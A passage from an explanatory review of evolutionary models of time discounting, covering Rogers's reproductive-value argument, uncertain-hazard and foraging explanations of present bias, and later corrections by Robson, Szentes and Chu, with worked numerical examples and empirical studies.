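
The discount rate averages 3.2 per cent over the twenty years, but nearly all of the loss in value comes in the first ten. At first, the most valuable recipient is usually the woman herself, and her reproductive value drops quickly as she uses up her childbearing years. As she nears forty, she is likely to have a teenage child whose reproductive value, even when halved for relatedness, exceeds her own. Children's reproductive value is still rising as they approach adulthood, so more delay causes little further loss.

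Later the children pass their own peak, and the discount rate rises again until grandchildren take over. The rate therefore rises and falls about once a generation, but the swings get smaller. At delays of more than fifty years, it settles at about 2 per cent for people of all ages, close to the figure from the simple formula.

The general pattern is the same with other data, but the peak shifts. With the Libyan or Utah data, women discount fastest in their late teens or early twenties, and with the Taiwanese data in their late twenties. Men discount fastest in their twenties if they become fathers at the ages Utah men did, and somewhat later otherwise.

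All these rates apply to survival. To convert them into rates for food or money, Rogers would have needed to know how much an increase in consumption helps people of each age and level of wealth, and he didn't attempt the conversion. The two kinds of rate are equal only if the same increase would help everyone who might receive it equally. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008) point out in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* that the same improvement in survival can take much more energy at one age than at another, so a calculation that counts only births and deaths leaves out part of the trade-off.

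### Why mortality makes little difference

The discount curves hardly moved when Rogers varied women's life expectancy from 20 years to 80, even though a high risk of dying young might seem a good reason to be impatient. He explains that a population with many deaths and no growth must also have many births, and that high fertility makes a later benefit worth more.

A simplified case shows another part of the offset. Suppose a 20-year-old woman can expect to have children at an even rate over the next five spans of five years. If nobody dies, she uses up a fifth of her reproductive value in the first span, so a benefit to herself at 25 is worth 0.80 of the same benefit now. Now suppose one woman in ten dies at the end of each span. This reduces the births she can expect at 20 from five spans' worth to about 4.1, so a survivor at 25 has 84 per cent of a 20-year-old's reproductive value instead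 of 80. Multiplying 0.84 by the 0.9 chance of survival gives the later benefit a value of 0.76, compared with 0.72 if the survivor's share had stayed at 0.80. In the full model, children make up more of the loss, because the benefit can go to one of them if their mother has died.

Rogers compares survival at two dates and lets relatives receive the benefit, while Robson and Samuelson's formula compares a creature's own births at two dates. This difference explains the apparent conflict between his result and their formula, in which the discount rate rises with mortality if births fall to keep the population size constant.

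His result also depends on taking the pattern of births and deaths by age as given. According to Chu and colleagues, Sozou and Seymour let this pattern evolve as well and found higher discount rates in species exposed to more unavoidable danger.

### Discounting by age instead of delay

In Rogers's results, a woman's discount rate for waiting from age 30 to 35 is about the same whether she makes the decision at 20 or at 30. It depends on how old she will be during the wait and hardly at all on how far off the wait is, so his model produces no preference reversals even though its discount rates are far from constant.

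Suppose a 20-year-old woman can choose between a benefit at 30 and one 30 per cent larger at 40. By the rates in the table, waiting through her thirties reduces a benefit's value by about 10 per cent, so she prefers the larger one. When she reaches 30, the same rates apply to her thirties, so she still prefers it.

Suppose the same four rates depended instead on the length of the delay, with 5.9 per cent for the first five years of any wait, 5.0 per cent for the next five, and so on. At 20 she would make the same choice, because her thirties are still ten to twenty years away. At 30, that decade is the first ten years of the wait. She would now want 72 per cent more to hold out until 40, so she would take the smaller benefit at once.

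The economist Robert Strotz and the psychologist George Ainslie had argued that people must reverse their preferences unless they discount at a constant rate. Rogers pointed out that they had assumed discounting depends on delay and not on age. Evidence that people discount distant delays less steeply therefore does not by itself explain why their preferences reverse.

Rogers's theory doesn't explain why people abandon their own plans either. He gives the example of a man who plans on Monday to diet on Tuesday, then gives in to a chocolate cake. Nobody's reproductive value changes much between Monday and Tuesday, so something else must explain the lapse.

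### Are young adults the least patient?

For delays of five to ten years, Rogers predicted that preteen children would discount slowly, young adults very fast, and older adults at rates in between. In support, he cited the common observation that young adults live as if there were no tomorrow, and their high rates of crime, which often benefits the offender at once and harms him later. He added that studies had found steep discounting among college students and shallow discounting among people nearing retirement.

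This evidence is weak. Physical strength and rivalry among young men could also explain why crime peaks early. The students and the older people took part in different studies, so age was not the only difference between them. Choices about money are also an imperfect measure of patience because, as Cohen and Ericson explain, they depend partly on factors other than time preference. A student who is short of cash may take the smaller sum today for that reason alone.

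Later studies comparing adults of different ages find a very small difference in the direction Rogers predicted. In *Aging and Economic Preferences*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined 50 articles covering 115,496 people and judged the effect of age trivial. Discounting fell with age, but the correlation was only −0.04, so age accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in discounting.

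That doesn't quite refute Rogers, because his theory implies only a small difference over the short delays that many experiments use. A benefit a year away is worth 0.94 of its full value to someone who discounts at 5.9 per cent, and 0.98 to someone who discounts at 2 per cent. Differences in income or in understanding of the task could easily hide a gap of that size.

Income does seem to matter. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) asked 596 Americans aged 20 to 80 to choose between hypothetical sums of up to $30,000, with delays of up to ten years. Older people were more patient, with a correlation of 0.13, which was stronger than in the combined studies. But among those aged 35 and over, patience rose with age only in the lower and middle income groups. Wan and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that money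 worries make people impatient and that older people cope with them better. Declining reproductive value does not obviously explain why the effect disappears among the better off.

The prediction about children has less support. In *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards* (Lee, de Groot and colleagues, 2013), 622 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 chose between €50 later and a smaller sum at once, and the older pupils were more willing to wait. In *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* (Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues, 2014), which used real waits and rewards, adolescents waited for the larger reward more often than either children or 18- and 19-year-olds. The drop in patience after adolescence fits Rogers's curve, but the children's impatience does not, and the second study had only 28 adolescents.

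Chu and colleagues offer an evolutionary reason why children might be impatient. Food eaten early builds a bigger body, which can then gather more food, so energy now is worth more to a growing child than the same energy later. Rogers's model leaves out bodily growth. When Chu and colleagues include it, they expect discount rates to be high in childhood, lower in midlife and high again in old age.

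Kageyama (2009), in *On the intertemporal allocation of consumption, mortality and life-history strategies*, also starts from the value of survival at each age, but includes what people will produce as well as the children they will have. In that model, time preference is lowest at around age twenty, close to the age when women in Rogers's model discount fastest. The predicted age pattern therefore depends heavily on what a model includes besides births and deaths.

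## Uncertain rewards and adaptive impatience, 1998 to 2012

Rogers tied a person's discount rate to her age. That leaves out the pattern that laboratory studies find most often, in which subjects discount more steeply over near delays than over distant ones. Economists call this present bias. Pigeons, rats and people often choose a small reward soon over a larger one later, but choose the larger one if both delays grow by the same amount. From 1998, biologists and economists tried to explain this as a sensible response to uncertainty or to the economics of finding food.

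### A hazard of unknown size

The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou began with a reward that may disappear before it arrives. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that it disappears. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt), and a creature that wants the highest average return should multiply the reward's value by that probability.

Sozou's creature doesn't know λ. Suppose that before it starts waiting, its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are the most likely but a few could be very high. The right weight is then the average of e^(−λt) over all possible hazards:

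Integrating over all λ ≥ 0 gives ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting in the strict sense. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the same integral as the condition for getting exactly that curve. With k at 0.1 a year, the weights compare as follows:

| Delay | Weight if the hazard is known to be 0.1 | Weight if it is unknown with mean 0.1 | Estimated hazard after surviving the delay |
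|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 30 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The two sets of weights start out almost equal and then separate as the reward survives. If the reward is still there after ten years, the hazard is probably low, because a high hazard would probably have destroyed it by then. After a time t, the creature's beliefs about the hazard again follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + kt).

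### Does an unknown hazard make anyone change their mind?

Suppose a woman with these beliefs can have 100 baskets of fruit now or 140 in five years. The later fruit has a weight of 1/1.5, which makes it worth 93 baskets now, so she takes the 100. If she can instead have 100 in ten years or 140 in fifteen, the values are 50 and 56, so she chooses the 140. Sozou's model explains this switch, which is known as present bias.

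A preference reversal occurs when someone changes their choice between two dated rewards only because both have come nearer. Suppose the woman has chosen the 140 baskets, ten years have passed, and both offers still stand. If she applied her original weights again from this point, she would value the 140 baskets at 93 and switch to the earlier reward. But her estimate of the hazard has fallen to 0.05, so the right weight for the next five years is 1/1.25, or 0.8. She therefore values the 140 baskets at 112 and keeps to her plan.

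This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If S(t) is the chance that a reward survives to time t, then at any time s before the first reward is due, the two rewards have weights of S(10)/S(s) and S(15)/S(s). Their ratio is S(15)/S(10) whatever s is, so the passage of time can't change the ranking. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved more generally that someone who updates her beliefs correctly sticks to her plans if and only if her pure time preference is exponential, however the hazard changes over time.

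The economists Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) claimed in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the usual reversal. They argued that the estimated hazard falls as the rewards survive, so the agent should become more willing to wait. But the woman in the example allowed for that fall when she made her plan, and the larger reward was worth 1.12 times the smaller one at both dates. Their conclusion applies to a planner who assumes that today's hazard estimate will never change. If she assumed a fixed hazard of 0.1, she would value the 140 baskets at only 85 per cent of the 100, plan to take the 100, and then change her mind in year ten.

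The usual reversal occurs only if the woman goes back to her original beliefs in year ten without having allowed for this in advance. A change in the hazard itself isn't enough. If she knew that a new hazard, again with a mean of 0.1, would replace the old one in year ten, she would give the later fruit a weight of 0.5 × 0.667 from the start. It would be worth 47 baskets to her, against 50 for the smaller amount, which she would choose at both dates. Natural selection might still produce a creature that reverts like this if most waits in its past involved new and unrelated risks, so that a fixed rule usually worked. Halevy suggests that people may apply such a hard-wired rule in experiments where it doesn't fit.

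Halevy also pointed out that, in the experiments behind present bias, researchers had questioned people only once and inferred that they would later change their minds. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) offered the same people a choice between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, first several weeks before the sooner payment and again immediately before it. Those who changed their minds were as likely to switch to the larger payment as to the smaller one. For money at least, present bias doesn't seem to lead to the reversals that many economists had expected.

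### Ageing and background danger

Halevy then asked whether the hazard could be death itself, even though adult mortality rises with age. If a woman doesn't know how robust she is, each year she survives is evidence that she is more robust than she thought. If she was uncertain enough to begin with, this evidence can outweigh the effect of ageing and lower her estimated hazard.

Life tables suggest that this is unlikely to hold for people with accurate beliefs. A life table already averages over frail and robust people, yet the hunter-gatherer death rates that Robson and colleagues use still rise with age. Someone whose beliefs matched these rates would discount the distant future more steeply than the near future. Halevy's demographic version therefore works only if people are too optimistic about late survival, and some evidence suggests they are. In surveys that Halevy cites, people judged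 their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately but overestimated their chance of surviving from that age to a later one.

In 2003 Sozou and Robert Seymour combined an unknown hazard with declining fertility. In their model, the estimated hazard falls the longer an animal survives, while its fertility declines at an increasing rate with age. In a simplified example, the estimated hazard starts at 10 per cent a year at the beginning of adult life and falls as in the table, while the rate of fertility decline starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points every year. The discount rate on the animal's own future is the sum of the two rates, which is 10 per cent at the start, 7 per cent after ten years and 10 per cent again after forty, so the animal is more patient in middle age than in youth or old age. The link they found between unavoidable danger and steeper discounting arises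 when the pace of ageing can also evolve.

Read and Read tested the age pattern in *Time discounting over the lifespan*. Among 123 people aged 19 to 89, the middle-aged discounted least and the old discounted most. This favours Sozou and Seymour over Rogers, but Wan and colleagues found older Americans more patient in a sample almost five times as large. Bagaïni and colleagues' review found a tiny correlation with age, but this can't settle the matter because a U-shaped curve can produce a correlation near zero.

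### Rewards that may arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin made the date of the reward uncertain. Their main example is a blackbird waiting beside a bush. The fruit is worth V and will most likely ripen at time T, but in each short interval before then there is a chance, q per unit of time, that it ripens early. Meanwhile crows may strip the bush at a known hazard rate r. At the outset, the fruit is worth

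V × [q ∫ e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)], with the integral running from 0 to T.

If the fruit still hasn't ripened after a time t, the remaining wait is shorter and q rises to q/(1 − qt).

Suppose the bird can watch either raspberries worth 100 calories, due in 10 hours, or blackberries worth 125, due in 20. It can't watch both, and the fruit it leaves unwatched will be gone by the time it gets there. For illustration, let q be 0.04 an hour for both bushes and r be 0.05.

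| Hours waited with neither fruit ripe | Value of raspberries | Value of blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Just under 10 | 100.0 | 90.9 |

At first the blackberries are the better prospect, largely because there is an 80 per cent chance that they will ripen early. That chance falls as hours pass without them ripening. The raspberries' chance of ripening early falls too, but this matters less because they are due soon anyway and are worth less. The bird should switch to the raspberries shortly after the fifth hour.

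The general proof uses the same two effects. As time passes, each reward gains value in proportion to its current value because it is nearer, and loses value in proportion to its full size because it hasn't come early. When the two rewards are equally valuable, the gains are equal but the larger reward loses more. So if their values cross, the larger reward must go from being worth more than the smaller one to being worth less.

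The bird switches in response to new information and benefits from doing so, although the switch looks like a preference reversal. It would have no reason to commit to its first choice. Pigeons in the laboratory sometimes do commit themselves. In experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green began in 1972, a pigeon pecked one of two keys to choose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could change its choice later. A third key removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used the third key much at first. Those that came to use it regularly were mostly birds that had often abandoned the larger meal, and many of them then waited for the larger meal.

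Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by assuming that a bird can see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Selection then favors an urge that suits the average case. In the experiments food never came early, so the urge made the pigeons choose badly, and with practice they learned to block it. The explanation fits the data well, although the data were over thirty years old when Dasgupta and Maskin proposed it. They say they are puzzled that birds didn't evolve a way to switch the urge off instead.

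The direction of the switch also depends on which reward might come early. If only the raspberries could ripen early, an hour without ripening would make them less attractive and leave the blackberries' prospects unchanged, so the bird might switch the other way. Dasgupta and Maskin rule this out by assuming that the chance of imminent early arrival, multiplied by the size of the reward, is greater for the larger reward. It is an open question whether that held for the ancestors of pigeons or people, and Dasgupta and Maskin call for studies of the choices that different species face.

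In *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, Fawcett, McNamara and Houston (2012) doubt that fruit is a good model for these experiments. An animal can usually feed elsewhere while fruit ripens, the risk of losing the fruit grows as it becomes more attractive to others, and ripening takes days while laboratory delays last seconds or minutes.

### Limited powers of discrimination

A creature could know all the risks and still choose inconsistently if its feelings were too coarse to register every difference between outcomes. In Netzer's *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (2009), selection shapes how strongly enjoyment responds to those differences. Enjoyment guides choices best when it responds most strongly where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful.

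If a creature could distinguish only 100 levels of satisfaction and spread them evenly across everything that could happen to it, two meals it chooses between every day might feel identical. It would do better to use most of the levels for the daily choice and accept mistakes in rare ones. Netzer uses this principle to explain why short-run and long-run interests conflict, so that people make plans and then depart from them.

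*Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice* (Adriani and Sonderegger, 2014) reaches a similar result without assuming that some choices are more frequent than others. In its model, the ability to tell two dates apart requires brain tissue that uses resources. Telling today from tomorrow justifies those resources, but telling 365 days from 366 doesn't, because any gain from getting that choice right is a year away and therefore adds little to fitness.

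Suppose a month's delay cuts the fitness value of food by 5 per cent, and a woman can have 100 baskets in 24 months or 103 in 25. She can't tell two such distant dates apart, so she picks the 103. Two years later she can distinguish now from next month. The delay makes the 103 baskets worth only about 98 to her, so she takes the 100. In this model the later choice is the correct one, and a reversal can occur only if the smaller, earlier reward is better for fitness. Economists who study self-control usually treat the long-run plan as the person's real interest. Adriani and Sonderegger conclude instead that people may postpone rewards more than is best for their fitness, and that being able to undo a poor early choice could explain why selection hasn't made people better at committing themselves.

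### Short-sighted rules and long-run intake

Biologists who study foraging had another reason to doubt that impatience is a mistake. David Stephens and colleagues argued that short-sighted choices can maximise an animal's rate of energy intake, but only in natural foraging conditions (summarised in Seinstra 2017). In 2001 Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays two kinds of problem. In the self-control problem, a bird chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In the other, which imitated feeding in a patch, it chose between staying for more food and leaving for a new patch.

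An example with invented numbers shows why the arrangement matters. In the self-control problem, each round begins with a 60-second pause, after which the jay chooses between 2 pieces of food in 5 seconds and 4 pieces in 15 seconds. A short-sighted jay ignores the pause and compares 24 pieces a minute with 16, so it takes the smaller reward. It then gets 2 pieces every 65 seconds, or 1.8 a minute. If it waited for the larger reward, it would get 4 pieces every 75 seconds, or 3.2 a minute.

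Now the jay travels for 60 seconds to a patch, where it finds 2 pieces after 5 seconds. It can stay 10 more seconds for another 2 or leave for the next patch. Over a long session, the possible earnings are the same as before. But the short-sighted comparison is now between 2 pieces in the next 10 seconds and 2 pieces in the next 65, since leaving means travelling again. The jay stays and earns 3.2 pieces a minute.

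The rule also gives the right answer when leaving is better. If the second helping took 90 seconds, staying would yield 1.3 pieces a minute in the short run, compared with 1.8 for leaving. Over the long run, a jay that always stayed would average 1.5 pieces a minute, less than the 1.8 for one that always left. The rule works because the long-run rate from staying is a weighted average of the rate from leaving and the rate from the extra wait, so it is higher than the rate from leaving exactly when the rate from the extra wait is.

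Stephens and Anderson reported that the jays followed short-sighted rules of this kind, which served them well in patches and badly in the self-control problem. Both problems offered food after delays, so a fixed dislike of waiting would not explain the difference in performance. Stephens and Dunlap later pointed out, however, that a bird that stays in a patch must still leave it before facing the same choice again, whereas in the self-control problem either choice leads straight to the next round.

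Fawcett and colleagues assumed that an animal understands its situation perfectly and asked what it should then do. For a reward of size R after a delay D, it should maximise

R e^(−αD) − γD,

where α is the rate at which rewards are lost and γ is what the animal could gain per unit of time by doing something else. If it has nothing else to do, γ is zero, and the animal should discount exponentially. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether the choice will come round again.

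Suppose an animal chooses once between 2 pieces of food in 5 seconds and 4 in 15, with a 1 per cent risk of loss per second, and could get 0.05 pieces a second elsewhere. After allowing for risk, the larger reward is worth 1.5 pieces more. The animal forgoes only 0.5 pieces elsewhere by waiting the extra ten seconds, so it should wait. If both delays grow by two minutes, the larger reward's advantage shrinks to 0.46 pieces but the animal still forgoes 0.5, so it should take the smaller reward and leave sooner. Pigeons and rats do the reverse, switching from the smaller reward to the larger as both delays grow.

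If the same choice recurs indefinitely and rewards are never lost, γ is the rate that the animal earns from the choice itself, and it should take the option with the higher rate. The small reward brings 24 pieces a minute and the large one 16. With 20 seconds added to both delays, the rates fall to 4.8 and 6.9, and the animal should switch to the larger reward, as laboratory animals do. But this works only if each choice immediately follows the last. With the 60-second pause from the jay example, the larger reward is better at every delay, so the animals' impatience remains a mistake unless they have reason to ignore the pause.

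Fawcett and colleagues extend the repeated case to an animal that can change its choice while it waits. They argue that if the animal knows both rewards are still available, it can disregard the time already spent and may rightly become less patient. But switching can be the better choice only if later rounds begin without the extra 20-second wait. Suppose the animal has waited out those 20 seconds and now has 5 seconds to go for the small reward and 15 for the large one. If every round includes the 20 seconds, switching gets it 4.8 pieces a minute, the same rate as the option it was right to reject.

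No single version of Fawcett and colleagues' model matches all the evidence. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which fits only the single-choice version, but the effect of longer delays fits only the repeated-choice version. The researchers also question the experiments, since few wild animals ever choose between two fixed rewards at two fixed delays. A squirrel that buries a nut, for example, gives up a meal now for the same meal later because food will be scarce in winter.

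### Risk in the world or impatience in the mind

Robson and Samuelson raise two objections to Sozou's model and to Dasgupta and Maskin's. First, both models discount future consumption only for the risk of losing it, but in a growing population a later birth counts for less even if it is certain to happen. Second, both assume that the creature's goal is to consume as much as possible, and Robson and Samuelson argue that an evolutionary model should derive the goal rather than assume it. Their own account of present bias relies on risks that a whole population shares.

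Multiplying Sozou's weight by e^(−gt) accounts for population growth at rate g and gives e^(−gt)/(1 + kt). With 2 per cent annual growth and k at 0.1, the weight at ten years falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The present bias remains, and an agent who updates correctly still keeps to her plans. For humans, the correction is close to zero over the long run.

Their second, more fundamental objection is that the models build unknown hazards and early arrivals into preferences, when these are features of the environment. A woman who wants as much fruit as possible and understands the risks will act as Sozou predicts without any inborn present bias. If selection had given her the bias as well, she would count the risk twice and value fruit ten years away at 0.25 instead of 0.50. Dasgupta and Maskin reply that the blackbird can't see the chance of early ripening, so selection has to build in an average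 response. That is plausible for a bird, but a person can often find out how reliable a promise is.

If people discount the future only because of risk, they should be more patient when they trust whoever promises the reward. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often when they had more reason to trust the person making the promise. In a similar model of adults by Cavatorta and Groom (2019), doubt about a promise can make people's discount rate decline with the length of the wait, even if their pure time preference is constant.

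Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's explanation. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between a hypothetical 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years and smaller sums immediately. They then asked the students how likely they thought they were to receive the delayed money. The perceived chance fell hyperbolically, as Sozou had assumed, and students whose confidence fell faster tended to discount more. But Sozou's explanation also implies that the steepest discounters should be those who mark a reward down most for a given amount of doubt, and Takahashi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. They concluded that doubt doesn't fully account for discounting and that some of it is plain dislike of waiting. With so few students, the test could easily have missed a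 moderate correlation. The link they did find is also uncertain, because the students gave their probabilities after making their choices and may have adjusted them to fit.

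## Corrections to the kinship model, 2008 to 2012

Rogers derived his 2 per cent from a gift that a mother makes at a certain age so that her daughter can have more when she reaches that age. In 2008 the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes described a small population in which mothers save for their children but never make that particular gift. They also found that Rogers had mistakenly valued all newborns equally, although some would inherit more than others. His general method remained valid, and models from 2008 and 2012 used it to calculate how patience should change over a lifetime.

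### Saving for a newborn

In Robson and Szentes's example, individuals live to age three at most. All reach age one, but survival after that depends on how much they eat. At ages one, two and three, each pairs with a partner of the same age, and the couple has two offspring. Food arrives only at age two, when everyone gets one unit. A two-year-old can eat it all, which gives her the best chance of reaching three, or save some for the offspring she has just had, who eat it at age one and become more likely to reach two. A single gene determines the share she saves, and she divides it equally between them.

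Suppose stored food keeps but doesn't grow. A rare type that saves a share s, in a population that saves s*, has a growth factor L that solves

L³ = L² + [1 + P₂(1 − s)] P₁(0) + (L − 1) P₁((s + s*)/2).

P₁ is the chance of surviving from one to two, and P₂ the chance of surviving from two to three, each for a given amount of food. P₁(0) applies to children whose parents were one or three at the birth and had nothing to leave. The last term covers children of two-year-olds, who inherit from both parents. At the evolutionary equilibrium, everyone saves the share s at which

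P₂′(1 − s) P₁(0) = ½ (L − 1) P₁′(s).

The one half is again relatedness. A mother can't tell which of her children have inherited her gene, and on average only half of them have.

Suppose, for example, that a one-year-old who eats c units of food survives with probability 0.2 + 0.6√c, and a two-year-old with probability 0.5√c. Mothers then save 39 per cent of their food, and the population grows by 27 per cent a period. A one-year-old with an inheritance has a 58 per cent chance of reaching two, compared with 20 per cent for one without an inheritance.

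### Why Fisher's measure leads to too little saving

Rogers used Fisher's reproductive value, which gives every newborn the same value. That can't be right in this population, because newborns with an inheritance are nearly three times as likely to live to age two.

Robson and Szentes therefore give each type of newborn its own value, according to how large a share of the distant future population will descend from it. An individual's value is the value of the offspring she has now, plus her own value next period multiplied by her chance of surviving and divided by L. With the numbers above, and a newborn without an inheritance worth 1, the two measures compare as follows:

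| | General reproductive value | Fisher's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn with an inheritance | 1.40 | 1 |
| Two-year-old | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Three-year-old | 1 | 1 |
| Three-year-old as a share of a two-year-old | 59% | 77% |

The last row matters most to a mother deciding how much to save. If she eats the food herself, she may live to age three and have another child, but she'll have nothing to leave it. If she saves the food, her daughter may live to age two and have both a child and food to give it. Fisher's measure counts the daughter's child but leaves out its inheritance, so it overvalues the mother's own survival. If everybody chose by that measure, saving would settle at 29 per cent instead of 39, and a mutation for saving more would spread.

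Fisher's measure works when newborns are all alike, as in the two-age model, but it fails here because the saving that Rogers wanted to explain makes newborns differ from one another.

### Why a mother may give nothing to a daughter of her own age

If the two-year-old also saves food for a daughter who is already one, she will receive it next period, at age two. This is Rogers's same-age gift. The daughter will then have her own unit of food and will divide it as her mother does now, so an extra mouthful will do as much for her as it would for her mother today.

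Only constants are left to compare. The mother halves the benefit for relatedness and divides it by L for population growth, so stored food has to return at least 2L units for each one she gives up. In the illustration, 2L is 2.54 and stored food returns one unit, so she gives nothing. Deaths don't reduce the average return, because the surviving children share the savings meant for those who die. Saving for a newborn is different because a one-year-old has no other food, and the first mouthfuls greatly improve the child's chances.

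A more general difficulty is that no single market rate can make all mothers indifferent about a same-age gift, because the delay before the gift arrives equals the mother's age when her daughter was born. In a stationary population, a woman who had her daughter at 20 needs an interest rate of 3.5 per cent a year to be indifferent, while one who had her daughter at 30 needs 2.3 per cent. Rogers used the average age of mothers, which gives a single figure but doesn't describe the choice most mothers face.

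Rogers had also described how the return on investment would fall until it reached the required 2 per generation. Robson and Szentes tested this in a version with a constant population, where saving becomes less productive as people save more. The return still settled too low for same-age gifts, because it depended on what parents saved for newborns. In a larger version, people could give food to any living relative and save as much as they liked. Two-year-olds then also fed their one-year-olds and saved for the child they would have at three, but still made no same-age gifts.

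Rogers's claim that selection produces preferences based on reproductive value therefore holds, provided the values allow for differences between offspring. People still act as if they were adding up their own reproductive value and that of the relatives their choice affects. The relatedness of one half still influences how much they save, but it doesn't by itself determine an interest rate, so Rogers's figure of 2 per cent doesn't follow.

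### An energy budget for a whole life

Rogers and his critics took fertility at each age as given. Chu and colleagues instead start with the energy an animal can gather, which depends on its age and body size. The animal can use this energy to have offspring, repair its body (which lowers mortality) or grow. To find the animal's discount rate, they take away a little energy at one age and calculate how much extra it would need later to keep its lineage growing at the same rate.

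Under the conditions they study, the best plan is to grow without breeding and then breed without growing, as mammals and birds roughly do. The two stages have different discount rates. Before maturity,

discount rate = (extra energy gathered per year ÷ energy cost of the growth that makes it possible) + the yearly rate at which growth becomes more costly.

After maturity,

discount rate = mortality + population growth + the yearly rate at which births become more costly in energy.

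Suppose a girl needs 10 baskets of fruit to grow by a kilogram. At 6, the extra kilogram lets her gather 0.8 more baskets a year, so her discount rate is 8 per cent. At 15, it adds only 0.2 baskets a year, so the rate is 2 per cent. At 25, with mortality of 1 per cent, a stationary population and no change in the energy needed for a birth, the rate is 1 per cent. At 42, mortality is 2 per cent and each birth takes 7 per cent more energy than it would have a year earlier, because conception takes longer and more pregnancies fail. Her discount rate is therefore 9 per cent, making it U-shaped over her life.

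Mortality doesn't affect a child's discount rate, because food given to a girl at five or at ten raises fitness only if she reaches maturity. Population growth doesn't affect it either, because neither meal leads to a birth until she is grown.

Population growth can even make an animal more patient when the choice is between a meal in childhood and one just after maturity. The adult meal helps to produce a birth straight away. The childhood meal produces a bigger body, which adds births throughout adult life. Most of these births come later than the one from the adult meal, so population growth reduces the childhood meal's relative value.

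The left side of the U depends on the assumption that extra size adds most to an animal's gathering at the start of life. This is doubtful for people, because human infants are helpless, as Chu and colleagues themselves remark, so an extra kilogram adds almost nothing to what they gather. Taken literally, the formula could then give a low rate in infancy and a peak later in childhood.

The right side depends on the growing harm from ageing. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money. Waiting costs explain why selection favors steeper time discounting*, use a similar model of growth but leave ageing out. When mortality is constant, growth stops once an extra unit of body brings in no more per year than the mortality rate. The discount rate falls to the mortality rate by maturity and stays there. They focus mainly on poverty. In their model, a poor adult resembles a small child because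 a little extra food or shelter would make a large difference to what they can do next, and waiting means going without that benefit.

### How gifts of food flatten the curve

A hungry six-year-old would benefit from borrowing food from her adult self, but she can't, and selection would not favour an adult who returned the food. A lineage can achieve much the same result if adults feed children, since everyone then receives food when young and gives it away when older.

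Suppose a stationary population has 100 ten-year-olds for every 80 thirty-five-year-olds. Each adult must give up 1.25 baskets of food for every child to receive one. If a basket at ten adds as much to fitness as two at thirty-five, this exchange raises fitness, and a mutation for feeding children will spread. As the gifts grow, children benefit less from each extra basket. In the best case, giving continues until a basket at ten adds only as much to fitness as 1.25 baskets at thirty-five. The average discount rate over those 25 years then falls from 2.8 per cent a year to 0.9 per cent, which reflects only the chance of dying.

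Chu and colleagues expect real transfers to stop short of this because children can't use unlimited food, fathers may be unsure which children are theirs, and a child whose parents die may starve despite what they have invested in it. So the U should flatten but not disappear. Their model also has only one sex, which makes parents give too readily. If a parent counts a child's gain at one half, the basket at age ten has to be worth 2.5 baskets at thirty-five before giving is worthwhile, and in this example the gifts would never begin.

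### Feeding a newborn or staying alive

In 2012 Robson and Szentes, now with Emil Iantchev, studied how sexual reproduction affects gifts from parents to their offspring. In their model, a parent of any age divides each year's food between herself and her newborns. The food she eats improves her chance of surviving the year, and the food she gives them improves theirs. The model assumes that nobody can store food, which the researchers think was roughly true before farming.

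Start without sex. If p is the parent's chance of survival and p₀(r) is the chance that a newborn who receives r survives, her marginal rate of substitution between food this year and food next year is

(L/p) × p₀′(r this year) / p₀′(r next year).

The first part is the familiar sum of mortality and population growth. The second depends on the parent's age, and compares how much an extra mouthful would help a newborn this year with how much it would help one next year. Hunter-gatherers get better at finding food until about 45. If parents who find more also give more, a young parent expects next year's baby to be better fed than this year's. Extra food is therefore more useful now, so she looks impatient. After 45, parents have less to give each year, so extra food will be more useful next year and they look patient.

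If a newborn's chance of survival is proportional to the square root of the food it receives, and gifts of food grow by 4 per cent a year, the benefit of an extra mouthful falls by 2 per cent a year. A 25-year-old parent with 1 per cent mortality will then discount food at 3 per cent. A 55-year-old man with 3 per cent mortality, whose gifts shrink by 4 per cent a year, will discount it at 1 per cent. Both maximise their fitness, although the younger parent's discount rate is higher than mortality alone would imply and the older one's is lower.

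These discount rates apply to food, and someone who could borrow freely would even out her gifts until the difference disappeared. Robson and colleagues reply that credit is still imperfect and that people's consumption still follows their income fairly closely. Two other parts of the argument are weaker. The model gives children falling discount rates only because the researchers assume that food protects younger children more, in a pattern they chose to match the evidence. Women over 45 rarely have newborns, so the prediction for older adults depends on gifts to older children and grandchildren, which the model leaves out.

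### Why sex can make parents more patient

In sexual species, two parents feed the same newborns. Each parent loses all of what she gives, but only half of the children who benefit carry her gene, so she gives less and keeps more for herself. Economists would call the children a public good, to which both parents contribute too little.

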